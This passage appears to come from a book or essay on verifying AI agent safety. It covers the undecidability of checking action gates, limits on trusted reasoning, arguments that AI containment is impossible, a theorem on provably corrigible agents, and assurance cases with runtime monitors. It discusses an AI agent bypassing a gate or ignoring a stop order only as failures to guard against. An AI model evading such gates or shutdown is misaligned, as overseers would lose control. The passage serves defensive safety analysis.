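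No algorithm can decide, for every gate, whether it satisfies S1. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given gate will ever execute an unapproved action. Take any program Q and build a gate that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, pays an unapproved invoice. This gate violates S1 exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

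The theorem applies to a checker that must handle every program, so it does not rule out a proof about one particular program, such as the proof for the small protocol's gate. An operator can also refuse to run any program without a proof, though this will mean rejecting some harmless programs. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to supply proofs for the actions they recommend, and checking a finished proof is a routine computation even when finding one is hard.

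Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar tradeoff in their recent paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and they show that a system that is accurate, and that people trust to be accurate, cannot always match human reasoning. For example, a program could query the system about whether the program itself will stop, then run forever if the answer is "yes" and stop if the answer is "no" or the system declines to answer. Either answer would be false, so an accurate system must decline. A person who trusts the system to be accurate can therefore conclude that the program stops.

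Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, concludes more broadly from limits like these that complete control of very advanced AI is unattainable. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. S1 does not require predicting what the agent will propose, so the argument does not affect it. The difficulty is more serious for a proof about the agent itself. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Ben Goertzel doubts that anyone could prove that a very capable system would keep its original goal, except for an imaginary design that needs infeasible amounts of computation. Rice's theorem neither confirms nor refutes this judgement about practical difficulty.

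### A theorem about agents that accept shutdown

S2 (nothing executes after a halt) holds whatever the agent is trying to do, but only for actions that pass through the gate. If the agent can find a way around the gate, its operators also need it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a result about agents that choose actions using a weighted sum of five scores. In order of priority, the scores are for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on the surroundings, and doing the task. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower-priority score can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one.

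For example, suppose that ignoring a stop order lowers the deference score by at least 1 point, while the other four scores together can rise by at most 10 points. If the deference score is multiplied by 11, ignoring the order loses at least 11 points and gains at most 10. An agent that maximises the total will therefore obey, however valuable the task is.

Nayebi first proves corrigibility for a single decision in which the agent and the human each have incomplete information. A second theorem covers decisions over many steps, and agents that create other agents. It allows for small errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning, and limits the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out.

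The theorem assumes that the agent chooses by this formula and that the scores measure the qualities they are named for. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model chooses this way. The truthfulness score also requires some way to determine what the agent believes, and "belief" is the same undefined term that made deception hard to specify.

Nayebi also shows that if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible. If the question covers only a fixed period, an algorithm can answer it efficiently, with a small chance of error.

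### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each claim and explicit assumptions. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long used such arguments, often called safety cases. The evidence can include proofs for some claims and tests or inspections for others.

Listing the assumptions takes work even with a machine-checked proof. The Ethereum Foundation examined a verification claim about SP1, software that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. The announcement of that claim had listed standard assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel, and less common ones, such as that memory behaves consistently. The Foundation then went through the published code to determine what it proved and what it only assumed, starting with the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

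Many assumptions can also be checked while the system runs. In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues include monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup before they fail. For a gate that handles payments and the tank, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | What to monitor | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
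| Every payment passes through the gate | Payments on the bank's record that are missing from the gate's executed list | Halt and find the other route |
| Overseers catch most harmful proposals | The share of planted errors they catch | Let the agent propose fewer kinds of action |
| The gate halts within 35 seconds of a stop order | The delay in regular drills | Suspend the agent until the delay is fixed |
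| The pressure rises by at most 0.4 bar a minute | The change between sensor readings | Turn off the pump |

Some assumptions cannot go in such a table. The operator has to replace the fairness assumption about overseers with a deadline before listing it, and the table will omit any assumption that nobody has noticed.

A monitor also has to detect a failed assumption before the failure does damage. Suppose the outlet blocks and the pressure starts rising by 1 bar a minute. If the tank is at 5 bar, the monitor detects the problem at the next reading, at 6 bar, and the gate turns off the pump. But if the tank is at 9.4 bar, the pressure reaches 10.4 before the next reading. To prevent this, the gate would have to turn off the pump at any reading above 8.9, which would lose half a bar of capacity every day to guard against a fault that may never happen.
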